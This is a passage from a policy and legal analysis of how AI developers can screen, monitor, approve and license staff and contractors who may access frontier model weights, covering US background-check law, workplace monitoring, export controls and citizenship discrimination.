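Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, asked how long someone must stay out of trouble before an old arrest stops being informative. They took about 88,000 people whom police in New York State had arrested for the first time as adults in 1980, and followed their criminal records for roughly 25 years. For each year they calculated the hazard, which is the chance of a new arrest among people who have avoided one so far:

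hazard in year *t* = people with a first new arrest during year *t* ÷ people still free of a new arrest when year *t* began

The hazard of a new arrest starts high and falls over time. Blumstein and Nakamura measured how long it took to fall to the arrest rate for everyone of the same age. For people first arrested at 18, it took 7.7 years after an arrest for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. It generally took less time for people who were older at their first arrest.

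They also made a stricter comparison, with people who had never been arrested. The risk stays slightly higher than that group's for much longer, so an employer has to decide how small a difference it can accept. This comparison seems more relevant to a developer, because most other applicants for jobs handling its weights will have clean records.

The study has limits here. It counted arrests, and a careful thief may never be arrested. Its subjects were mainly young people who had committed street crimes, so its results are weak evidence about a 35-year-old engineer who stole a customer database. Sales of model weights by employees are also so rare that they would hardly affect arrest rates. I think the study is still a good reason to question any rule that treats a conviction from fifteen years ago like one from last year.

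Most insiders who betray their employers would pass any check for convictions. Most of the saboteurs whom Keeney and colleagues studied had never been arrested. Edward Snowden and Ana Montes had no convictions when they got their clearances. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with no criminal record, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him. The lifetime bar on handling pathogens, which Congress passed in October 2001, would not have excluded him.

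### Whether AI needs a bar

A broad bar would therefore miss most of the dangerous people and exclude many harmless ones. It would also deprive developers of some useful staff. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, pleaded guilty two years later to writing banking malware in his youth. Security teams value that kind of knowledge, but a rule modelled on the pathogen law would permanently bar him from access to weights.

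"Computer fraud" is a poor category for such a rule because some older convictions may rest on conduct that the law no longer covers. Until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, prosecutors in parts of the country could charge people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose.

The better argument for legislation is that it could give developers access to criminal records. Without a law authorising checks, a developer can't search the FBI's fingerprint records, may lack authority under the GDPR to look at convictions, and has to defend each refusal under fair-chance rules. A statute could solve these problems without listing disqualifying crimes. Congress could copy the nuclear rule by requiring a full record check for anyone with access to weights, whoever employs them, and letting the developer judge what the record means. If legislators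 also wanted to disqualify people automatically for some convictions, they could limit this to offences such as espionage and trade-secret theft, with a time limit and a waiver.

### An eight-year-old conviction in California

Suppose that in November 2026 a staffing agency proposes an engineer to maintain the storage system that holds a developer's frontier weights. In 2017 she used a former colleague's login to copy a customer database, and in October 2018 a federal court sentenced her to 18 months in prison for computer fraud. She left prison in January 2020, finished three years of supervised release, and has had no trouble since.

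No statute excludes her, and her court conditions have expired. The developer should still check the export lists, though her offence gives no particular reason to think she is on them.

Finding out about the conviction can also be difficult, because California bars most screening firms from reporting a conviction more than seven years after the sentence, release or parole. She was released less than seven years ago, so firms could report her conviction until January 2027. If the judge had given her probation instead of prison, they would probably have had to stop reporting it in October 2025.

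How the developer may use the information depends on where its office is. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids employers with five or more workers to consider most convictions more than seven years after sentencing. The ordinance covers contract and agency work. The developer couldn't lawfully reject her for the conviction there, even though the report that revealed it was lawful.

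In Mountain View, 35 miles away, only the state rules would apply. The developer would make a conditional offer through the agency and then compare the offence with the job. The two are very directly related, because she copied valuable data with someone else's login and the job would give her the means to copy far more valuable data. In her favour, she has spent nearly seven years out of prison without another offence. The developer would also have to consider whatever she sent in reply, such as references from clients who had trusted her with sensitive systems.

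The developer could probably refuse her this job lawfully. Its case for refusing her would be much weaker if the job were labelling data for a public model, or if she could reach the weights only with a second person's approval. A sensible developer might offer her one of those jobs instead.

Other industries would treat her inconsistently. The banking bar would no longer apply unless her crime was on the list of financial offences, and she could get a port worker's card. A nuclear plant's operator would decide for itself whether to give her access. She could never work with anthrax, and if she had served at least a year in prison, she would need a waiver for the most sensitive clearances.

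## Consent to checks, monitoring and access

The storage engineer would have had to sign a form before anyone could lawfully order the report that revealed her conviction. If she got the job, she would probably sign another allowing the developer to monitor her work, and a manager would have to approve her access to the storage system. None of these three forms of consent covers the others, though they are easy to confuse. The worker consents to the background check and the monitoring, while the developer consents to access by deciding that a particular person may use a particular system. Permission to check someone's past doesn't allow a company to read their messages, and a clean report doesn't entitle anyone to open a file of weights.

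### What US employers must tell the candidate

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers most background checks that a US employer buys from an outside firm, including criminal record searches. It generally doesn't cover searches the employer does itself.

Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, the employer must first tell the person in writing that it may obtain a report. This notice must be a separate document that contains nothing else, so the employer can't bury it in a long application form. But the employer can hand it over with other hiring papers, according to *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, a guide from the California Chamber of Commerce. The person must then authorise the report in writing.

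If the employer wants to reject someone because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The National Law Review advises that five business days is generally long enough to wait for a reply. If the employer then rejects the person, it must send a second notice that names the screening firm and explains how to dispute errors.

These rights are limited. In *Walker v. Fred Meyer*, covered by JD Supra, a federal appeals court held that the act lets people dispute a report with the screening firm but not directly with the employer. SHRM's *Court Rules Job Applicants Don't Have Right to Explain Accurate Background Checks* describes another appeals court's ruling that the act gives no right to explain an accurately reported conviction. A technician whose report lists a stranger's crime can therefore get it corrected, but one with a real conviction needs another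 law, such as California's Fair Chance Act, for the right to explain it.

It is unclear whether the employment rules protect people who aren't employees. In *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), Federal Trade Commission staff wrote that the rules may cover independent contractors and volunteers, which would presumably include an unpaid adviser to an AI developer. The staff also thought that refusing someone an assignment because of a report can trigger the notices, even if the person's pay stays the same. But several district courts have excluded independent contractors, because the act defines employment purposes as evaluating someone "as an employee".

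According to SHRM's *Does the FCRA Apply to Background Checks for Independent Contractors?*, companies hesitate to follow the FCRA's rules for contractors because a contractor who has signed an employee's form may later use it as evidence of being an employee. The lawyers and screening firms SHRM interviewed recommend following the same steps with a form that doesn't use the word "employee". This costs a developer little money and avoids having to guess whether a court would apply the FCRA.

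### When a staffing agency orders the report

The federal and Californian rules apply to whoever takes each step, so the duties can be split between the agency and the developer.

| Step | Who must act |
|---|---|
| Notice and written permission | The agency if it orders the report, and possibly the developer if it required the check |
| Copy of the report before a rejection | Whoever intends to reject the worker because of it |
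| Notice after a rejection | Whoever rejected the worker |
| Copy on request under California law | Whoever receives the report, though they can pay another firm to send it |

FTC staff confirmed in a letter to a screening company that an employer that rejects an applicant because of a report must give the notice. A developer that reads an agency's report and refuses the worker should therefore assume it must send the copy and notices, even though it didn't order the report.

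It can be unclear when a rejection happens. *Getting to Know You* (2020), a set of slides on screening by staffing firms, cites a case against Wells Fargo in which a jury had to decide whether marking someone "ineligible" in a screening firm's system already counted as an adverse decision. If it did, the copy of the report should have gone out before anyone marked the file. An agency that automatically applies a developer's pass mark could make the same mistake many times a day.

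The slides also advise agencies to get the candidate's consent before showing a report to a client. If a developer wants to inspect the file behind an agency's "cleared" certificate, the original consent form needs to cover that disclosure. An agency that regularly passes reports to clients may also count as a screening firm, with all of a screening firm's duties. However, FTC staff took the view that an agent doesn't become a screening firm merely by sharing a report with the company it obtained the report for.

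Rhodes (2019), in *Staffing Agency Sued for Alleged Background-Check Violations*, describes what can happen when the steps come in the wrong order. A New York agency hired a man to train hospital staff to use computer systems. The day after he started, it fired him, telling him that his background check had revealed open criminal charges. He said the charges were inaccurate and sued over the missing notices, and the court refused to dismiss the class action. If the agency had placed him at an AI developer, he would also have started work there before it read his report.

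### The Lyons objection

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) gives candidates more information than federal law does. Section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires the notice to name the investigating firm and describe the nature and scope of the inquiry. If the candidate ticks a box to request the report, whoever gets it from the firm must send the candidate a copy within three business days, even if the candidate passes.

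The act also covers more kinds of report than federal law does. Federal law defines an "investigative" report as one based on personal interviews, for example with neighbours, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that California's definition covers information from any source. A violation can cost $10,000, or the actual damages if they are higher.

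Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities protect themselves from economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), he argued that this law in effect prevents companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. He didn't explain the harm, but a report that listed a suspicious payment or a front company would show a foreign agent what investigators had found and what to hide better next time. The notice alone could make an agent withdraw and apply to a less careful company.

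Lyons asked Congress to give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and to override state laws that prevent such checks. He also wanted mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

His concern is reasonable, but he overstates the obstacle. The act allows the checks but makes them visible to the candidate. Its notice and copy rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so the problem arises mainly in routine screening. The act's main rules also apply only to reports from outside firms. A developer with former intelligence officers on its staff could do much of the research itself, though California would still usually require it to give the candidate any court records it found. The state's general privacy law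 may also let candidates ask what other information the company holds about them.

Even if California's law were overridden, the FCRA would still require an employer to send someone a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting them because of it. The national security exception in the U.S. Code covers only federal agencies that are deciding on access to classified information or investigating its loss, so a private developer can't use it, however dangerous its model is.

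Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, propose a narrower override than Lyons does. Congress would suspend only the state procedures that cause the problem, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. They also suggest that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the developer a recommendation, but this could make the government a reporting agency under the FCRA. FTC staff reasoned that the government's personnel office isn't one because it sends its files to other parts of government and not to a third party. That reasoning wouldn't cover a recommendation sent to an AI company, which is a third party. The government might still fall outside the act for another reason, such as charging no fee, but Congress should settle the point first.

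The case for letting candidates see their reports is that reports contain mistakes. SHRM reported on a 2015 lawsuit by a man who said that he lost a job at Amazon because his report wrongly listed a cocaine conviction, and that he never had a chance to correct it. Mistakes about foreign ties are probably harder to avoid than mistakes about convictions, since investigators may have to match common names across languages and have no court file to check. Lyons himself says that researchers in foreign talent programmes frequently don't know that a government is behind the sponsor, and a candidate in that position could give a good explanation if asked.

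The compromise in the federal exception is better than either permanent secrecy or a copy within three days. When the investigation ends, the agency must give the person the report with classified details removed, and tell them what kind of investigation it was. Congress could allow a similar delay for people with access to frontier weights, and have an independent official review the evidence in the meantime.

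### Consent to monitoring in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept a call or message in transit, but generally allows it if one party has consented. Employers therefore ask workers to sign a monitoring notice, or show them one at every login. Courts often infer consent when someone keeps using a system after a clear warning.

The monitoring notice has to match what the company does. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls, and a supervisor listened to a personal call in which she discussed a job interview elsewhere. A federal appeals court held that her consent to sales-call monitoring did not cover the personal call. Similarly, a contractor who has agreed to have their commands logged on a server hasn't clearly agreed to have their phone calls recorded.

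California and several other states require everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it, so a contractor's signed consent doesn't cover the other person on the call.

New York, Connecticut and Delaware also require employers to give written or electronic notice of monitoring, and new employees in New York must acknowledge it. These laws refer to employers and employees, which leaves a gap for agency workers when the agency is their legal employer but the developer monitors them. The simplest solution is for the developer to give its own notice to everyone with a login. California already requires larger companies to tell employees, applicants and contractors what personal information they collect and why.

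American workers can rarely refuse monitoring and keep the job, so their consent is mostly an acknowledgement that the company warned them.

### Why European regulators distrust consent

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, thinks workers can seldom consent freely because they depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. Its example of valid consent is a film crew shooting in part of an office, where staff who don't want to appear get an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffer no penalty. No developer could offer a similar alternative to an engineer who objects to logging on the machines that hold its model weights.

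The usual alternative to consent is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the developer must identify a real need, such as preventing the theft of its weights, show that the monitoring is necessary to meet that need, and weigh the need against the effect on workers. If a law requires the monitoring, the developer can rely on that legal obligation instead. Either way, it must tell workers what it collects, and it will usually have to assess the risks in writing before starting intrusive monitoring. German employers generally also need the agreement of the works council, an elected body of employees, before introducing software that can monitor staff.

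Monitoring can be unlawful even when staff have been given notice. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read private messages that an engineer sent to his brother and fiancée from a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. Those courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

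Temporary staff can easily miss the notice that they are being monitored. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator fined Amazon's warehouse company in France €32 million, mainly for monitoring workers in excessive detail. It also found that the company had not properly informed its temporary workers. Amazon appealed.

### Lie detectors

A worker's consent makes hardly any difference to whether an American employer may use a polygraph. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a test, and workers can't waive this protection in advance. Congress passed the law because private companies were running very large numbers of tests and rejecting people based on results that scientists did not trust. The ban also covers anyone acting in the employer's interest, so a developer can't avoid it by asking a staffing agency to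 run the test.

Government employers are exempt. The federal government can also test the staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors, who might one day include people working on a classified project at an AI company. Some guard companies and drug manufacturers may test workers too. A guard company that protects a power plant could test applicants for guard jobs there, but the exemption does not obviously extend to a data centre that holds commercial models.

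The exception most useful to a developer covers investigations of a specific loss, including industrial espionage. If somebody had copied the weights, the developer could ask an engineer who had access to them to take a test, provided it reasonably suspected that engineer. It would have to explain its grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand. It couldn't dismiss the engineer for refusing or for a bad result without other evidence.

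### What workers sign before they get access

An access agreement sets out what a person promises in return for access. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) would require everyone to sign one before access begins, with obligations that increase with the job's sensitivity level.

Workers at every level acknowledge that the developer monitors them. From SenL-3, they also accept duties concerning foreign contacts and second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel and acknowledge that sensitive actions need two people's approval. At SenL-5, weight custodians also accept rules specific to their role and restrictions that apply after they leave. Everyone signs again each year and after a new screening, a change of level or a change in the text they sign.

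The limits on second jobs suit employees better than contractors. An evaluator may test models for three AI companies, and a developer that forbids other clients may make the evaluator look like its employee under California law. The developer would do better to ask the evaluator to disclose other clients and keep each one's information separate. Rules on reporting foreign contacts also need careful drafting, since a rule that covers every call to a parent in Mumbai will produce many reports but help catch very few spies.

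Restrictions after departure are harder to enforce. California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a custodian of weights can usually leave for a rival immediately. The developer can still require the person to return equipment and keep secrets. Cloudaware's *PS-6(3) Access Agreements*, which reproduces a control from the US government's catalogue, calls for people to acknowledge any "legally binding" post-employment duties before they first get access. A developer that also lists unenforceable duties may frighten honest people without gaining any remedy against dishonest ones.

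According to government guidance in myctrl.tools' *PS-6 Access Agreements*, an organisation should have agreements for all contractors and other external personnel who may need its data, systems or network. Each agreement should state the level and method of access. It may also limit access to certain hours or places, or to people who have passed extra vetting. A GPU technician's agreement, for example, could allow access to one named building between nine and five, with no remote login.

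### Approving people by name

The developer's own consent should name a person. If it approves only "support staff from the vendor", the vendor can send anyone, including someone hired the day before. American rules for classified work provide a model. When one contractor sends someone to another's classified facility, the request traditionally gives the visitor's name, citizenship and clearance, the purpose of the visit and the dates.

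A developer could use much the same form, adding the exact systems the person may use, the checks they have passed and the name of the employee responsible for supervising them. Someone other than the manager who wants the work done should sign it, because that manager is under pressure to meet a deadline. A replacement would need a new approval, even to cover one day of sick leave. Foreign nationals may also need a government licence, which the developer's approval can't replace.

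A vendor may pass work to a subcontractor the developer has never heard of. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for another needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. The client can approve each subcontractor, or give general permission and keep the right to object to changes. General permission may be adequate for a labelling firm that handles public data. The developer should approve any subcontractor whose workers could access weights, and then each of those workers, and its contract with the vendor should require both approvals.

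Named approval would have helped only a little in the Mythos Preview case. It would have made clear that the contractor's permission did not extend to friends on Discord, but it would not have stopped someone else from using the contractor's login.

### What a signature cannot do

An agreement binds only those who accept it. A visiting researcher who was given an account as a favour, without being asked to sign anything, may have few obligations to the developer. Trade-secret law might still apply, but the developer would have to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and giving access to someone with no duty of confidentiality would weaken its case. A signature from the researcher's university may not help if the researcher never personally accepted the terms. The developer can avoid most of these problems by setting up its systems to block account creation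 until the account's user has signed.

A confidentiality agreement can't stop someone from lawfully reporting wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants must mention this protection or refer to a policy that does. A company that omits this notice can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker under the act.

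The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to obstruct reports to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving regulators confidential information. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

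Protection from retaliation is patchier for outside workers. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final text does not. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It covers self-employed people, volunteers and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and no agreement can waive its protections. A cleaner who saw an unlocked server room could use the directive to report a breach of EU law, regardless of any agreement they had signed with the cleaning company.

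## Foreign nationals and export licences

A developer that approves foreign workers for access may also need a government licence, because American law treats some conversations with them inside an American office as exports.

### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. A company can release it by handing over a file, showing someone a screen or explaining a design aloud. Sharing the information with that person requires a licence if sending it to their country would require one.

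The term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people granted asylum, as well as US citizens. The definition is the same whoever employs the person, so it applies to an agency technician just as it does to a member of staff.

The country assigned to a person can depend on which rules apply. Under the EAR, it is the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules for military technology, count every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who was born Iranian and later became Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR and as both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR.

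### Whether weights are controlled

As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Department's control list specifically covers model weights, though one did for 22 months. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created that entry, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as a control on certain AI model weights (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025). It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53.

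The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that contained this entry. The entry remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS removed a companion rule, which had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

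Export law can still apply to model weights. An unlisted item can need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular product.

### The June 2026 letter

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter about both models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter as telling Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

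The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available. Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped build the company's two newest models, lost access to them.

Nobody had accused those employees of anything. Anthropic said in a statement published by MLex (2026) that the government had learned Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that people could use the model to find and exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

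Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On paper, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could then use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but not the model with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access, starting with US organisations for Mythos 5.

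The letters left unclear how they applied to outside workers. The first covered every foreign national, regardless of employer. The second, as Mayer Brown describes it, exempted "employees", which may not include an engineer employed by an agency. It is also unclear whether permanent residents lost access. RUSI quotes "foreign national", which ordinarily includes them, but Mayer Brown writes "foreign person", which excludes them under export law.

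HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it might be able to obey a similar order without shutting everyone out. For agency staff, it would first have to get the information from the agency or the worker.

### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter treated sending queries to a model as a "release", even though the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown calls this novel. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, and the act would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

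The letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian employee in San Francisco, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

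The weapons tests that Khawam and Schnabel worry about are a better argument for regulating some queries, because an answer that contains controlled technology can be an export even if the model is not controlled. Their reasoning depends on what each answer contains, so it would not justify a ban on using the model to fix a spreadsheet.

A court may never rule on whether the June letter was legal. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over losing Fable 5, but the Commerce Department withdrew the controls within days, which may leave a judge little to decide.

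The November rule that removed ECCN 4E091 also addressed remote access to chips, but not to models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop buyers from avoiding chip controls by renting computers in third countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law, and questions whether BIS had the authority for all of the new rule. The rule does not determine whether a foreign contractor may query a model, but it suggests that BIS now takes a wider view of its powers than it did in 2014.

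By early December, no second letter against a particular model appeared to be public, although a company that received one might not disclose it. Anthropic nonetheless warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Technology control plans

Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades. They comply with it by using a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel want AI developers to do the same. No frontier developer appears to have published such a plan, so what follows applies other industries' practice to AI.

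BIS looks for six elements in a plan. The first is management commitment, which in practice means a senior person who can refuse access even when a project is late. The second is physical security. A developer would need to keep unauthorised people from seeing controlled material on screens or hearing it discussed in meetings, which is difficult if agency engineers share an open-plan office with the research team.

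Information security usually consists of permissions and a record of who opened which file. Khawam and Schnabel point out that a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file, so they propose logging its inputs and outputs instead. The log would deter misuse and give the developer evidence if it had to report a violation. But it might also contain controlled technology, so a foreign contractor who reviewed it could need a licence.

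Personnel screening could follow Khawam and Schnabel's three grades. Training has to come before the first day of access. Self-evaluation is an internal audit, which should check whether contractors who have changed projects now need a licence.

### Contacts and nationality

Nationality is a crude guide to whether someone will pass technology to a foreign government. ITAR section 126.18 provides a better test. It lets a foreign company that the State Department has approved to receive American military technology share that technology with employees from other countries if the company has screened them or their host government has cleared them.

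The company must screen for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, such as China, Russia and Iran. These contacts are travel to those countries, personal or business ties there, and a salary or home there. Khawam and Schnabel's vetting questions also cover the travel and the personal and business ties. Nationality alone does not rule a person out, but an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to be a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must also have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement.

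Someone born in China who has lived in Britain for twenty years and rarely goes back could pass this test, while a British consultant on a Chinese company's payroll would probably fail. Family ties are harder to judge, because continuing contact with a country's nationals, such as a parent in Shanghai, also counts.

An American developer can adopt this test, but section 126.18 does not authorise the developer to share military technology with foreign staff in the United States. The developer still needs a licence or another exemption to do that.

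Section 126.18 of the ITAR covers only "regular employees". Agency workers can count as regular employees if they work long-term, full-time and exclusively for the company, under its direction, have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and come from an agency whose only role is to supply them. An evaluator with three clients would not qualify, because they do not work exclusively for one company.

### Applying for a licence

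If a foreign worker needs controlled technology and no exception applies, the developer must apply for a licence. Some EAR exceptions cover nationals of partner countries. Chinese nationals have nothing similar, according to Khawam and Schnabel, even though more of the top AI researchers trained abroad come from China than from any other country.

A deemed-export application to BIS covers one person. The developer describes the technology, explains why the person needs it and encloses the person's résumé. Officials read the résumé for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. Other departments, including Defense, can review the application. An executive order gives officials 90 days to resolve the application or escalate it to the president, but the clock can stop while they wait for information. BIS may approve the application on condition that the developer follows its technology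 control plan.

Until the licence arrives, the developer must keep the worker away from the controlled technology. The worker can still do everything else, such as studying a model with public weights or writing software that isn't controlled. But a short contract could end before the licence arrives, just as it could end before lengthy vetting finishes.

Employers that sponsor foreign workers for several common visas, including the H-1B, must certify to the immigration service whether the job will require an export licence. When a staffing agency sponsors the worker, the agency signs the certification, even though the developer holds the technology. If the developer later moves the worker to a more sensitive project, the agency may not know that its answer is out of date.

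Licences under the ITAR are harder to get because the State Department has a policy of denying them for Chinese nationals. A developer can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel therefore think developers may have to exclude some people from tests designed to elicit weapons information, but not from using models generally.

Sending controlled technology from the United States to a London office is an ordinary export, whatever the recipient's nationality. If the office then shares it with an Indian colleague in London, that may be a "deemed re-export" to India. An American engineer who takes controlled files on a business trip abroad can also be exporting them.

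### Discrimination by citizenship

In the United States, a company cannot legally hire only American citizens for most jobs, even if it is worried about export law.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or dismiss. The people it protects are almost the same as those export law does not count as foreign, so the two laws conflict much less than employers often assume.

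| Worker | Foreign person under export law? | Protected against citizenship discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including a dual citizen | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | Usually, though someone who delays applying for citizenship can lose protection |
| Refugee, or person with asylum | No | Yes |
| Engineer on a temporary work visa | Yes | No |
| Foreign citizen in an office abroad | Yes | No, but local law may protect them |

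An employer may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it. The deemed-export rule does not demand citizenship, because it requires no licence for permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore see controlled technology on the same terms as an American.

A developer can lawfully turn down an engineer on a temporary visa because the job would need an export licence, but it can't turn down an American citizen because she was born in Tehran. Federal law separately bans discrimination by national origin, and the ban's national security exception covers government security programmes, not a company's own precautions.

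In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims. The company had combined its export checks with the process for confirming that new employees may work in the United States, and had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. Export law didn't require the passport, because it doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

An earlier settlement involved a situation closer to contract work. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 after it misread the ITAR and excluded non-citizens and dual citizens from a document-review project.

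In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had cited export law to turn away refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in February 2025. A rejected worker can still bring a claim without the government's help.

The safest approach is to decide first whether a job involves controlled technology. If it does, the developer can ask every candidate whether they belong to any of the groups that need no licence. It should keep the answers separate from the documents that prove permission to work. Telling an agency to "send citizens only" puts both the developer and the agency at legal risk, because the law also covers agencies that refer workers for a fee.

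Offices abroad must also follow local law. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race and protects agency workers from discrimination by the company that uses them. A London office that barred every Chinese contractor to comply with US export rules might therefore break British law. Similar conflicts in allied countries were one reason the State Department introduced section 126.18 in 2011.

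### The dispute over foreign staff

Some people want much stricter rules than the present ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. He doesn't appear to have offered evidence for the figure. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he favours mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. Before the June letter, officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to reporting by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite.

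The argument for excluding nationals of some countries applies even to loyal staff, because their governments could coerce them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work, and the government can threaten relatives who still live in China. In the stock-market filing that Constantin quotes on false identities, Anthropic also warns that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

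The case of the OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recorder gives this argument some support. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claim that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets home for the engineer's wife and son. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights. He is a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025, so a ban aimed at Chinese nationals would not have excluded him.

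A citizenship rule would not have stopped Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes or Edward Snowden, who were all American. A state that can't place one of its own nationals at an AI company can still bribe an American or take over an honest contractor's login. Excluding foreign nationals makes theft harder for that state, but nobody knows how much harder, because there are too few public cases from AI companies to compare the risk by nationality.

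The harm from excluding foreign nationals is easier to estimate. Khawam and Schnabel cite the research centre CSET's finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. If American developers rejected these people, some would join competitors, including Chinese ones.

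These figures overstate how many people a ban on foreign persons would remove, because "foreign-born or foreign-educated" includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. The companies don't publish figures for their own staff or contractors. A developer could count the foreign persons who can access weights or run weapons tests, and they would probably be a small fraction of its workforce.

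For those people, I think the substantive-contacts test is better than a nationality ban. It would distinguish a researcher who left China as a child from one with a paid post at a Chinese military university, and it can also catch an American citizen with such a post. The test depends on honest answers, so a trained agent might pass it, but a ban would also let that agent through if they had an American passport.

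## Limiting, monitoring and ending access

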